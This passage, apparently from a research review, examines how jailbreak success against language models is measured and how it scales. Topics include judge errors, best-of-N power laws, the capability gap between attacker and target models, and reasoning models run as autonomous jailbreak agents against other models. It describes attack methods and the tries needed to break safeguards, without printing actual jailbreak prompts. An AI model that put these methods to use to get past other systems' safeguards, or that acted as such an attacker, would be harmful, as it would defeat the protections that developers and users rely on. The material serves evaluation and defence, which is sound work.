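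Nikolić's group found that larger models did not lose less accuracy when jailbroken, but more recent evidence suggests that more capable models do. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. The losses were larger on questions that required reasoning than on those that mainly tested recall. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks degrading a model's answers when arguing that it is safe to release.

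The two studies tested different things. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and encodings that need no attacker model. The earlier study included PAIR and TAP, which use an attacker model to rewrite the request, and these were among the methods that reduced accuracy most. Zhu's group also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak. They showed that a capable model can answer well while jailbroken, but not how much accuracy it would lose under an automated rewriting search.

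### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The quantities must make sense to compare, and the rates must measure them accurately. A 2023 study did not meet the first condition when it reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG. It counted the best of 392 replies to each request for its own method, but GCG got only one reply. With 392 tries, a request that has a 1% chance of success on each try will succeed at least once 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging a new medical treatment by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival.

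Nguyen and colleagues showed that a test's settings can reverse the ranking of two methods. With the original settings, the first method beat the second by 64% to 32%. When they limited both to five replies per request, the first lost by 16% to 66%. The new limit also reduced the first method's five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole change.

Judge errors can break the second condition even when every method has the same budget. With one reply per request, the expected success rate is

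measured rate = (share of jailbreaks recognised × true rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)).

Suppose jailbreak attempts succeed 50% of the time against each of two models, and the judge classifies 80% of replies correctly for both. For the first model, it recognises 76% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counts 16% of failed attempts as successes, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. For the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, which gives a measured rate of 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies. Researchers would need to report a judge's errors separately for each model and method to rule this out, but they rarely do.

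A test request can also be invalid if the developer's policy doesn't forbid answering it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities that a published test set lists as forbidden. They judged that answering only one of them would clearly break the developer's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

None of this makes a search less useful for finding examples. A single reply that a competent person has confirmed as a success proves that a jailbreak exists, whatever the success rate.

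### Human review and a separate final judge

The simplest remedy is for people to read the replies that the search reports as successes. There is usually only one per request, so this takes much less time than reading every reply. It can change a comparison considerably, as hand grading did for TAP and PAIR. This review catches false positives but not jailbreaks that the judge wrongly marked as failures, and on technical subjects the reviewers need enough expertise to spot errors in a fluent reply.

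Jenny, Dentan and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Surgery*, found that their automated judge was good at recognising refusals and irrelevant replies but often accepted vague ones as useful, so they used it only to discard clear failures. A model then ranked the remaining replies by comparing them in pairs, and a person read the top three before deciding whether the attack had succeeded.

Where human review is too expensive, a separate final judge can help. Suppose the judge steering the search produces a false success on 60% of requests, and a final judge checks the one reply selected for each. If the final judge has a 1% false-positive rate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's, only 0.6% of requests end as false successes. If both judges make the same mistakes, the figure is still 60%. The final judge therefore needs to work differently from the first, for example by using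 a different model and instructions.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several accepted replies for each request. In the earlier example, with 90 independent tries and a 1% false-positive rate, requiring two accepted replies instead of one lowers the chance of a false success from 60% to about 23%. However, a real jailbreak that works only once no longer counts.

### Why partial answers can still matter

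A stricter judge can miss harmful replies, because a reply can do harm without being complete or correct. Nguyen and colleagues point out that in cases such as harassment, the text itself may be enough to cause harm. A threatening letter does not need to be accurate. They also note that incoherent or only partly useful replies may still cause harm in some contexts.

How much a reply reveals depends on what the person asking already knows. Suppose the detective novel has eight suspects. One reply reveals that the murderer is not a member of the family, which leaves three suspects. Another reveals that the murderer was outdoors at midnight, which leaves one of those three. If a judge scores each reply 0.5 and counts only scores above 0.5 as successes, as Nguyen's group did, it will record two failures even though the person asking now knows who the murderer is.

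## How success grows with the number of attempts

Once a judge can recognise success, even a simple search can work by making repeated attempts. Best-of-N is the simplest search of this kind. It randomly varies the request, sends the new version to the target in a new conversation and passes the reply to the judge. It repeats this until the judge accepts a reply or it has made N attempts. No attempt depends on the result of an earlier one, so the program could send all N prompts at once.

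Best-of-N is therefore the baseline that any guided search has to beat. PAIR, TAP and TRAP do extra work to use the target's replies, which is worthwhile only if they find more jailbreaks than the same number of unguided attempts would.

### Ten thousand tries in 2024

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested eight text models, all now superseded, on 159 HarmBench requests. They made small random changes to how each request was written, keeping it readable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when each was sent once, unaltered. It complied with 41% within 100 altered attempts and 78% within 10,000. All eight models complied with at least half of the requests within 10,000 attempts. On GPT-4o, a run of up to 100 attempts achieved a 50% success rate and cost nine dollars.

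People checked every reply that the judge had accepted, so false positives explain little of this growth. But the standard for success was fairly loose, because a reply counted if it contained some relevant information, even if incomplete.

The figure for 100 tries is probably somewhat too high. The program stopped at the first success, so the record for each broken request is a run of failures ending in one success. To estimate the success rate at smaller budgets, the researchers shuffled each record many times and counted how often the success fell within the first N places. A request that was broken on its 5,000th try therefore adds 0.02 of a success at N = 100, even though its first 100 tries all failed. Shuffling never lowers the count, because a request broken within its first N tries still counts as a full success.

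Many of the successes were due to chance. When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful prompts again, the prompts worked only about 20% of the time on average across text, images and speech, and about 30% for text alone. The researchers also found no pattern that separated the successful variations from the failed ones.

Varying the prompt still helped a great deal. On three models, trying 500 variations of each request succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeating the plain request 500 times. Setting the target's temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from its replies, lowered the final success rate on text by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Much of the useful randomness therefore came from the prompts.

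When each try has a small chance p of working, the chance that at least one of N tries works depends mostly on N × p. A prompt that is ten times as likely to work therefore needs about a tenth as many tries for the same chance of success. In one test, adding another known jailbreak to every variation cut the number of tries needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

### Forecasting the curve

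Success rose steadily over several orders of magnitude, and Hughes and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted most of the curves:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b).

The constants a and b are fitted to each model. When the attack success rate (ASR) is close to 1, −log(ASR) nearly equals the failure rate, so failures approximately follow a power law in which every tenfold increase in N divides the failure rate by the same factor.

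The published success rates against Claude 3.5 Sonnet rise slowly with the number of attempts, from 41% at 100 to 78% at 10,000. The curve −ln(success rate) = aN^(−b), where N is the number of attempts, passes through both points when a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28. It gives about 63% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000. Each further tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the share of requests that have not yet succeeded.

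The formula lets a developer estimate the success rate for a large number of attempts from measurements on a small number. Hughes's group fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the success rate at 10,000. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text, and 4.6 points when they included similar forecasts for images and speech. The forecasts were consistently too low for models on which the attack's final success rate was high.

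### Why the curve rises so slowly

A power law is surprising because repeated tries at a single request should not produce one. If every try has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance that all N fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. The overall success rate rises slowly because it is an average over requests of very different difficulty.

Suppose a test set has three groups of requests of equal size, and each try at a request succeeds with probability 0.1, 0.01 or 0.0001, depending on the group. The table gives the share of each group that a search breaks within N tries.

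| Tries (N) | Chance 0.1 | Chance 0.01 | Chance 0.0001 | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 0.1% | 25% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 10% | 70% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63% | 88% |

The search breaks the easy requests within the first 100 tries, and most of the later progress comes from the hardest group. If every request had the average chance of success per try, 0.0367, the search would break about 98% of them within 100 tries instead of 55%. An average chance per try is therefore a poor guide to the success rate at large N.

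*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) works out when such an average gives a power law. The same pattern appears when models make repeated attempts at mathematics problems. In both cases, the failure rate fell exponentially on each item, but the average across the whole set fell much more slowly.

They prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of requests with chance p is proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0, and, under mild conditions, only if it is. In other words, the share of requests whose chance is below some small value x must be proportional to x^b. Intuitively, the requests that have not yet succeeded after N tries are mostly those with a chance below about 1/N, and their share is proportional to N^(−b).

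This also explains an exception in the 2024 data. On Llama 3 8B, a small open model, success rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the search found a successful jailbreak for every request on this model within its budget, so there was no long tail of very hard requests to slow the rise.

How hard a jailbreak is seems to depend partly on the request. When Hughes's group ranked requests for each model by the number of tries they took, the rankings correlated at between 0.6 and 0.8 for most pairs of models. If a test set had more of the hard requests, success would rise more slowly with the number of attempts on many models, so a fitted exponent depends on the test set as well as the model.

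### What the exponent means for a defender

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chances per try follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives, for large N,

failure rate ≈ C × N^(−α),

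where C depends on α and β but not on N. The exponent α measures how scarce the very hard requests are. A small α means that there are many of them, so the failure rate falls slowly.

Feng's experiments used three attack methods, two targets and two judges, and the fitted α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. The table shows what these values imply, with 0.5 added for comparison.

| α | Hold-outs left after ten times as many tries | Extra effort needed to halve the hold-outs |
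|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 71% | about 100 times as many tries |
| 0.5 | 32% | 4 times as many tries |
| 1.44 | 4% | 1.6 times as many tries |

A small α is better for a defender who faces a persistent attacker. One sentence in the paper has this backwards and contradicts the paper's own formulas. With an α of 0.15, a request that has failed 1,000 times will probably fail many more times. But a model that looks safe after 100 tries has almost no protection against someone who can make 10,000 if α is 1.44.

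The exponent does not measure how many requests fail on the first try. In one comparison on GPT-4.1 mini, one attack method led after a single try, but a second had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 tries, the second method's success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the first. A developer who tests each request only once could therefore prepare for the method that is weaker over many tries.

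The value of α depends on the attack method and the judge as well as the model. On GPT-4.1 mini alone, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.99. Neither of the two targets was a frontier model, so these values can't be assumed to hold for current frontier models.

The Beta distribution makes forecasts from small samples much more accurate. The obvious alternative is to estimate each request's chance of success from 100 tries and use that to calculate the success rate over 1,000. A request with a true chance of 0.0001 will show no success in 100 tries 99% of the time, and its estimated chance is then zero, which makes it look unbreakable however many tries are made. Across twelve combinations of attack, target and judge, this method missed the true success rate at 1,000 tries by an average of 12.0 percentage points.

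Feng and colleagues reduced the error to 1.7 points. They used the 100 tries to estimate α for the whole set and then applied

ASR at N = 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^α.

If a search succeeds on 60% of requests within n = 100 tries and α is 0.3, the share of requests on which it still fails after N = 1,000 tries should be 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 20%, for a success rate of 80%. Testing more requests usually improves the estimate of α more than making more tries at each. In a simulated example with 10,000 tries in total, the estimate was most precise with about ten tries on each of 1,000 requests.

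The same formula can estimate how many tries an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In three test cases with a target of 95%, it forecast 466 tries when the true number was 484, 382 when it was 320, and 197 when it was 223. These estimates are useful, but the extrapolation was short because they started from 200 measured tries.

The Beta distribution also assumes that every request has a chance above zero of being broken on each try, so the predicted success rate approaches 100% as N grows. Feng's group describes a variant in which a share u of the requests can never be broken, and success levels off at 1 − u. Measurements cannot fully separate the two cases. If 10,000 tries at a request all fail, a per-try chance of 0.0003 or higher is unlikely, but a chance of 0.00001 remains possible. Hughes and colleagues suggest that best-of-N might eventually break any request, but they are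 extrapolating from a curve, and they add that much larger experiments would have to confirm it.

### Is it really a power law?

Two papers from 2026 question whether the curve keeps this form at large N, and they disagree about the reason.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that a strong attack can push growth from a power law into a faster, exponential regime. Their formula is

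failure rate ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN).

The constant ν has the same role as α. The new constant μ is −log of the chance that the safest request in the population gets a safe reply on one try. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, this chance is 1, μ is 0 and the power law remains. If the attack instead leaves even the safest request with a 0.1% chance of an unsafe reply on each try, μ is about 0.001. The exponential factor then has little effect at 100 tries, but at 10,000 tries it multiplies the failure rate by e^(−10), or about 0.00005.

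In experiments by Halder and colleagues, the success rate followed the power law when requests had no added adversarial text. Adding text optimised to weaken refusals made success grow faster than the power law on a small open model, but a stronger commercial model kept to the power law even under attack. They conclude that the shape of the curve depends on how strong the attack is relative to the safety training.

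Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, denies that there was a clean power law in the first place. The paper adapts a "trap model" from the physics of glass, in which particles escape at random from traps of varying depth. Each reply starts on the safe side of a barrier and has a chance

p = e^(−A − H/T)

of crossing it. A is a barrier fixed by the request, H is a further barrier that changes with every variation, and T is the sampling temperature. If E is the effective barrier of a request once the variations have been averaged out, its chance per try is e^(−E). Biroli assumes, and the data roughly confirm, that E follows a bell curve across requests.

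A bell curve contains fewer extremely hard requests than a power law requires. The exponent at which the failure rate falls therefore keeps rising with the number of attempts N, roughly in proportion to log N. On a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. With a stricter judge, the exponent was lower throughout but still rose from 0.13 to 0.65.

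Biroli then fitted the trap model to results from up to 100 variations of each request and forecast the share of hold-outs at budgets up to 10,000. Across two Qwen models and three ways of labelling the replies, the typical forecast was off by a factor of at most about 1.2, compared with up to 2 for the Beta distribution and up to 20 for a plain power law. These forecasts were tested on data outside the fitted range, so the trap model's advantage is more than the closer fit expected from having five adjustable parameters instead of the Beta distribution's two.

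On this account, the faster growth that Halder's group reports would be a side effect of small test sets. In the three-group example, only the hardest group is left at 10,000 tries, and 12.3% of all requests have still not succeeded. That share falls to 4.5% at 20,000 tries and 0.6% at 40,000. The first doubling divides it by 2.7 and the second by 7.4, whereas under a power law every doubling would divide it by the same number. The curve becomes exponential because the set contains no requests with a chance below 0.0001. If it also had a group with a chance of 0.000001, the change would take about 100 times as many tries to appear.

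Biroli checked this by drawing random subsets of the 400 test requests, and larger subsets did depart from the predicted curve later. The point of departure also depended on the judge. On the smaller Qwen model, the departure came at about 110 tries with a lenient judge, while the trap model's estimate for a stricter judge was about 20,000. The early departure was partly due to false positives. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of 97 hand-checked replies that only the lenient judge had accepted were harmful.

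This is good evidence that a small test set can produce an apparent crossover, but it does not settle the dispute. Biroli tested variations that amount to random noise, not the optimised text that produced the faster regime in the other experiments. Such text might really give every request some minimum chance of failure. Biroli's models were also small, with three to nine billion parameters, and most of the experiments added the noise directly to the network's internal representation of the request, which requires white-box access. Results from a smaller test that changed the text itself fitted the same form. Repeating Halder's experiment with more and more requests would show whether the crossover stays where it is or keeps moving to larger N.

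Under either paper's account, whether the exponent rises with N or an exponential factor takes over, a power law fitted to a small number of attempts will underestimate the success rate of an attacker who makes many more. The 2024 forecasts were too low for the models that were easiest to break, though shuffling the records may account for some of that error. Feng's remaining errors were also more often underestimates than overestimates. A power law seems safe enough for predicting the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100, but a developer worried about a million attempts should treat the prediction as a lower estimate.

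### When a hundred tries are really one

All of these formulas assume that the N tries are different. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Depth, Not Breadth* that one of their own attacks did not meet this assumption. It produced the same prompt every time, and they had set the target's temperature to 0 with a fixed random seed, so its 100 tries were in effect one try repeated 100 times. Inspection did not reveal the problem, because every stored reply really did come from the model.

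They raised the temperature to 1 and reran all the experiments. They also recommend checking runs by counting the distinct replies to each request, taking the median over requests and dividing it by N. This ratio was between 0.97 and 1 in most of the corrected runs. A low value is only a warning, since a filter that blocks every prompt with the same message also produces identical replies.

A high value does not guarantee N useful tries either. A chatbot that words its refusal to reveal a murderer's name in 100 different ways passes the check, but if its decision to refuse hardly varies, the attacker learns little more than from a single refusal. Near-duplicate prompts, like those that Morasso's group pruned, cause the same problem.

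For a fixed number of replies, varying the prompt is always at least as good as repeating it. Suppose half of the possible variations always work on a request and the other half never do. Trying two different variations succeeds 75% of the time, while sending one variation twice succeeds only 50% of the time. Biroli proves the general result. Repetition can make sense if another reply to the same prompt takes less compute than a reply to a new one, for example because the model has already processed the prompt.

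The number of attempts also affects how to interpret a defence's results. Zhang and colleagues found that a defence can stop nearly every individual attempt and still fail against someone who keeps trying, unless something limits repeated queries.

### Searches that learn from replies

Best-of-N laws do not cover PAIR, TAP or TRAP, because in these searches the chance of success changes as the search goes on. If p_k is the chance on try k, given everything that has happened before, the chance that all N tries fail is

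(1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_N),

and this equals (1 − p)^N only if the chance stays the same throughout. A search that learns should raise it. With a constant chance of 1%, ten tries succeed about 10% of the time. If each failure raises the next chance by one percentage point, from 1% on the first try to 10% on the tenth, they succeed 43% of the time.

The chance that a query succeeds can also fall, as it does when PAIR's attacker model gets stuck in a loop. A curve fitted to the first few queries would not predict such changes. If a search carries memory from one request to the next, the result for each request also depends on which requests came before it, so the results cannot be treated as independent.

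Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula for independent tries might not describe adaptive attacks, and Biroli explicitly leaves PAIR and GCG out of the trap model. Independence depends on whether the attacker uses the replies, not on how sophisticated the prompts are. One of the methods in Feng's experiments was a language model trained to write jailbreaks, and the Beta formula still applied because its prompts were independent draws.

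The laws can also apply to whole runs of a guided search. For example, each of PAIR's separate streams can count as one try. The laws then describe how success grows with the number of streams, but not how it changes when rounds are added to a stream.

Counting attempts also leaves out the other computation that a guided search needs. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares methods by the computing resources the attacker uses. It covers refinement, repeated sampling, genetic algorithms and optimisation, and finds that methods that rewrite prompts use those resources more efficiently than optimisation does. The paper describes the results with a saturating exponential, a curve that climbs quickly at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. A best-of-N power law has no ceiling below 100%, so the two curves can look alike over the measured range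 but give very different forecasts for an attacker with far more resources.

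## How much the attacker model's ability matters

Some attacker models write much better prompts than others. In the experiments by Morasso and colleagues, plain TAP's success rate ranged from 41% to 94%, depending on the attacker model. A published success rate therefore applies to a particular combination of attacker model, search method and target, and it can go out of date when a better attacker model appears.

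The capability gap is the difference in general ability between the attacker model and the target. It isn't obvious in advance whether a more capable target should be harder or easier to jailbreak. A capable chatbot told not to reveal a novel's ending is more likely to notice that answering "Who is missing from the sequel?" would give it away. But a weaker chatbot may be protected by its failure to follow an elaborate framing.

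### Success as a function of the gap

Panfilov and colleagues, whose comparison of search methods put TAP first, studied this gap in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025). The first version covered more than 500 attacker-target pairs, and the 2026 version covers more than 600. They ran four attacks, including PAIR and TAP, on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 tries at each, and used an independent judge to score the results.

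They measured ability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law. More able models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more able than the attacker. To describe this with a formula, they converted the exam scores to logits:

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 75% has a logit of 1.1, and 90% has a logit of 2.2. The conversion stretches the top of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 95%, which halves the number of errors, counts for as much as a rise from 50% to 68%.

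The researchers converted the attack success rate (ASR) in the same way and fitted a straight line:

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

Each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds of success by e^1.73, or about 5.6. A straight line in logits becomes an S-shaped curve in percentages, because a success rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. For a target that scores 60% on the exam, the formula gives these success rates:

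| Attacker's exam score | Gap | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1.25 | 5% |
| 45% | −0.61 | 14% |
| 60% | 0 | 31% |
| 75% | 0.69 | 60% |
| 90% | 1.79 | 91% |

An attacker exactly as able as its target succeeds on about a third of the requests. An attacker needs a score of about 70% to succeed on half. These figures apply to searches of up to 25 tries, and allowing more tries would probably raise the success rates.

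Six hundred pairs are weaker evidence than 600 independent tests would be, since about 25 attackers and 25 targets are enough to make them. But *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* (Nathanson, Williams and Matuszek, 2025), by a second group, reports a similar pattern in more than 6,000 conversations between attackers and targets with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters. Replies tended to be more harmful when the attacker was larger relative to the target. The correlation was 0.51, so relative size accounts for about a quarter of the variation in harm. Average harm also varied more between attackers than between targets.

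Some of that variation reflects refusals rather than skill, since even a highly able model is a poor attacker if it refuses to write jailbreaks. Attacker models that refused more often caused less harm, with a correlation of −0.93.

### Which abilities help an attacker

An attacker's social-science scores on the exam predicted its success better than its science and mathematics scores. Panfilov and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion matters, and they advise developers to measure how persuasive and manipulative their models are. Their guess about persuasion is reasonable for searches that write readable, persuasive prompts, but the evidence is indirect. A written exam in psychology or economics does not test persuasion, and models that do well in one subject usually do well in the others.

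An attacker model's general ability also leaves much of its success at finding jailbreaks unexplained. In the experiments by Morasso's group, for example, plain TAP did much better with Granite 3.3 as its attacker than with Llama 3.3, a larger model.

Training an attacker model specifically for the task can matter more than its general ability. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small open model to persuade a larger one to misuse its tools. The larger model was a 32-billion-parameter agent with access to things like bank records, and the attacker could only send it messages. An attempt succeeded if the agent carried out the forbidden action, so the result did not depend on a judge's opinion.

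Training raised the attacker's success rate from 1.7% to 67.0% on the hardest tasks, which the researchers had kept out of training. It took 156 GPU-hours on A100s, a data-centre chip from 2020. The trained attacker also succeeded on 56.0% of tasks against Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model it had not trained against.

For comparison, the slope of 1.73 implies that an untrained attacker would need to raise its exam score from about 30% to 87% to improve its odds by that much. The tasks were different, so this only illustrates the scale. Panfilov and colleagues list trained attackers as a limitation of their study. Their formula uses only the exam score to measure an attacker's ability, so it can badly underestimate a small model trained to attack.

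### Targets that don't fit the curve

The same researchers also fitted a separate line for each target. The target's score is constant within each fit, so a good fit supports only the attacker's half of the formula. Testing the target's half requires comparing targets, and that comparison shows large exceptions. Early Llama models were far more robust than their exam scores predict, which may reflect more extensive safety training. Their robustness is consistent with the poor results of PAIR and TAP against Llama 2.

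Such a target has a lower constant in the formula. Suppose extra safety training lowers the constant from −0.79 to −3.79. An attacker as able as the target would then succeed on 2% of requests instead of 31%. To get the same protection from general ability alone, a target that scores 50% on the exam would have to score 85%.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the safeguards of leading AI companies, has argued that a target model's ability matters little to its resistance. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares models' robustness with their scores on GPQA, an exam of difficult science questions. In a linear fit, exam scores account for about 10% of the differences in robustness between models (R² = 0.097). In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Davies (2025) described the same data as a slight positive trend and credited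 the large improvements in safeguards to targeted investment by companies.

The attacks behind this figure came from a public competition, not from the Institute's own experts. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break the rules of 44 simulated workplaces and services. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that the organisers then ran a selection of 4,700 successful attacks on 19 models. The correlation between ability and robustness was weak. For example, GPT-4.5 was much more capable than GPT-4o, but its robustness did not increase by as much, and o3-mini and o4-mini had similar ability but very different robustness.

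Every model faced the same collection of attacks, so the comparison does not test whether more capable attackers succeed more often. It conflicts with the gap formula only on the effect of the target's ability. The formula predicts that more capable targets are clearly harder to jailbreak. If an attacker scores 60%, its success rate should fall from 31% to 12% when the target's score rises from 60% to 75%.

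Several differences between the two studies could hide such a benefit:

- The competition's models were all leading models of their day, whereas Panfilov's group deliberately chose a wide range of sizes and abilities. A trend that is clear over a wide range can be hard to see over a narrow one.
- The attacks could not adapt to each new target, as a live search does.
- Many of the attacks hid instructions in data that the agent had to read, such as web pages or emails. An agent can fall for these without answering any request that its safety training taught it to refuse.
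- Nineteen models are not many. If all of them are in the comparison, an R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.17 to 0.67.

So the Institute's figure is consistent with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. But like the Llama exceptions, it suggests that among models of roughly similar ability, differences in how developers train them matter more than differences in ability.

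AISI's experts also test complete products, including the monitoring models, which companies can strengthen without making the target model more capable. AISI notes that a more capable system may be easier to attack if its monitors do not improve too. Panfilov's experiments used models without monitors, so the time an expert needs to defeat a product does not test the formula from those experiments.

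Studies of model size are just as mixed. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (2026) found that vulnerability fell steeply with size within the Llama and Qwen families, but that size did not reliably predict vulnerability across families. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025), which tested a single attack, found that larger models were easier to jailbreak within most families, but not within Llama 3.

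*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie et al., 2025) may explain part of the disagreement. It found that larger text-classification models were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training, but they needed fewer examples to learn from training against attacks. If the same is true of chatbots, a target model's ability protects it mainly by making its safety training more effective, and the benefit depends on how much of that training the developer provides.

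### People as attackers

Panfilov and colleagues also use their formula to forecast how well human testers will do. If people's ability stays fixed while models improve, the models will eventually become more capable than the people attacking them, and the attacks will stop working. The forecast uses an exam score to place people on the same scale as models, which is questionable because exam scores predict even attacker models' success imperfectly.

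People also get better at attacking models as they share methods, build tools and learn from each new defence. Davies reported that the Institute's attacks had become more sophisticated whenever defences improved, and that its team had still jailbroken every system it tested. By the end of 2025 there was no sign of the decline that the forecast predicts, though these tests do not refute a forecast about future models. Human experts can also use an attacker model, and the relevant gap is then between the target's ability and the combined ability of the expert and the attacker model.

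### Reasoning models as attackers

The searches in earlier sections support the attacker model with techniques such as branching, pruning and libraries of strategies. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested how well an attacker would do without them. They used reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply and can plan an approach without showing the plan to the target. Each attacker received a harmful request and one set of instructions, then held a ten-turn conversation with the target.

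Four attackers each tried 70 requests on nine targets, sending 25,200 messages in total. Three models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, scored every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker and a target, and Grok 3 a target, so both graded some of their own replies. The researchers scored 100 replies themselves, and their average scores agreed closely with the models'.

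| Attacker | Requests with a top score on at least one target | Average score over all turns |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.85 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | 2.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 1.70 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 0.55 |

The paper's headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got a top score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. This rate can be high even if most pairings fail on any given request. If each pairing had only a 10% chance of success, independently of the others, 98% of requests would succeed at least once.

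The results for individual targets give a better idea of the typical success rate. With four attackers trying, the share of requests that got a top-scoring reply ranged from 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3, with Llama 3.1 70B at 32.86% and GPT-4o at 61.43%. Given these figures, no single attacker can have averaged more than about 60% across the nine targets. That is still far higher than when the researchers sent the requests directly, which got top-scoring replies to only about 4% of them from even the most compliant target.

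Both attackers and targets varied widely, and exam scores would not have predicted how the attackers behaved. Qwen3 235B is large and generally able, but it often revealed its plan to the target or lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped once it had succeeded, sometimes because it recognised what it had done and refused to continue. Grok 3 Mini kept making requests after it had succeeded, which explains why it has the highest average score but not the highest success rate.

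To check whether reasoning explained DeepSeek-R1's results, Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but does not reason before replying. Its average score was 0.89, about half of R1's. Only four of the 900 replies it elicited got the top score, but that figure is not comparable with R1's 90%, which is a percentage of requests. The test covered ten requests, so the four replies could represent success on up to 40% of them. The average scores suggest that reasoning helps an attacker, but it is not enough by itself, because Qwen3 235B also reasons and scored lower than DeepSeek-V3.

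The attackers were also less autonomous than the title suggests. The researchers refined the attackers' instructions through extensive testing. When they instead gave the attackers only a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attackers did not appear able to succeed. However, anyone who has good instructions can reuse them with little effort.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones have replaced them. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025), which had models attack copies of themselves, gives the best evidence of a trend across generations. The gap between attacker and target is zero in these tests, so the formula predicts the same success rate, about 31%, for every model. But newer models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 did much better than the older GPT-4o. This suggests that attacking skill grew faster than resistance over this period, although the newer models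 may instead have had weaker safety training or been more willing to attack.

### Old models and new attackers

A deployed model does not get better at resisting attacks unless its developer updates it, while the attacker models available to the public keep improving. Each new generation of models can undermine the safety training of earlier ones, a pattern Hagendorff's group calls "alignment regression."

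The gap formula gives a rough idea of how quickly protection can erode. We can compare an old model that scores 50% on the exam with a second one that has the same score but the stronger safety training described above, with a constant of −3.79, assuming the slope is the same for both.

| Best available attacker's exam score | Ordinary old model | Old model with stronger safety training |
|---|---|---|
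| 50% | 31% | 2% |
| 70% | 66% | 9% |
| 85% | 90% | 31% |

In this example, stronger safety training delays the problem, but the second model eventually becomes as vulnerable to the 85% attacker as the first was to an attacker of its own level. Neither target has changed, so the second model's test results from its release would still look as good as they did then.

Attacker models with open weights matter most. A company can train its commercial model to refuse to write jailbreaks, and the correlation of −0.93 in the experiments by Nathanson and colleagues suggests that this is effective as long as the refusals stay in place. But AISI points out that people can cheaply remove such refusals from a model whose weights they have. A new open model can therefore increase the risk to every older system, regardless of what the new model's developer intended.

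For this reason, Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to test deployed systems again whenever a substantially stronger open model appears. The work by Nellessen and Kachman suggests doing the same when someone publishes a model trained specifically to attack, even a small one. If the new test goes badly, a company that hosts the old model can retrain it, add other safeguards or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this to copies that people have already downloaded.

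## Why safety training leaves prompts to be found

The jailbreaks that stronger attackers find in an old model would have worked when it was released, so safety training must have left them there.

### Average-case and worst-case behaviour

Let f(P) be the chance that the target gives a forbidden answer to prompt P, and let D(P) be the share of ordinary traffic that consists of P. Two different numbers then describe the model's safety:

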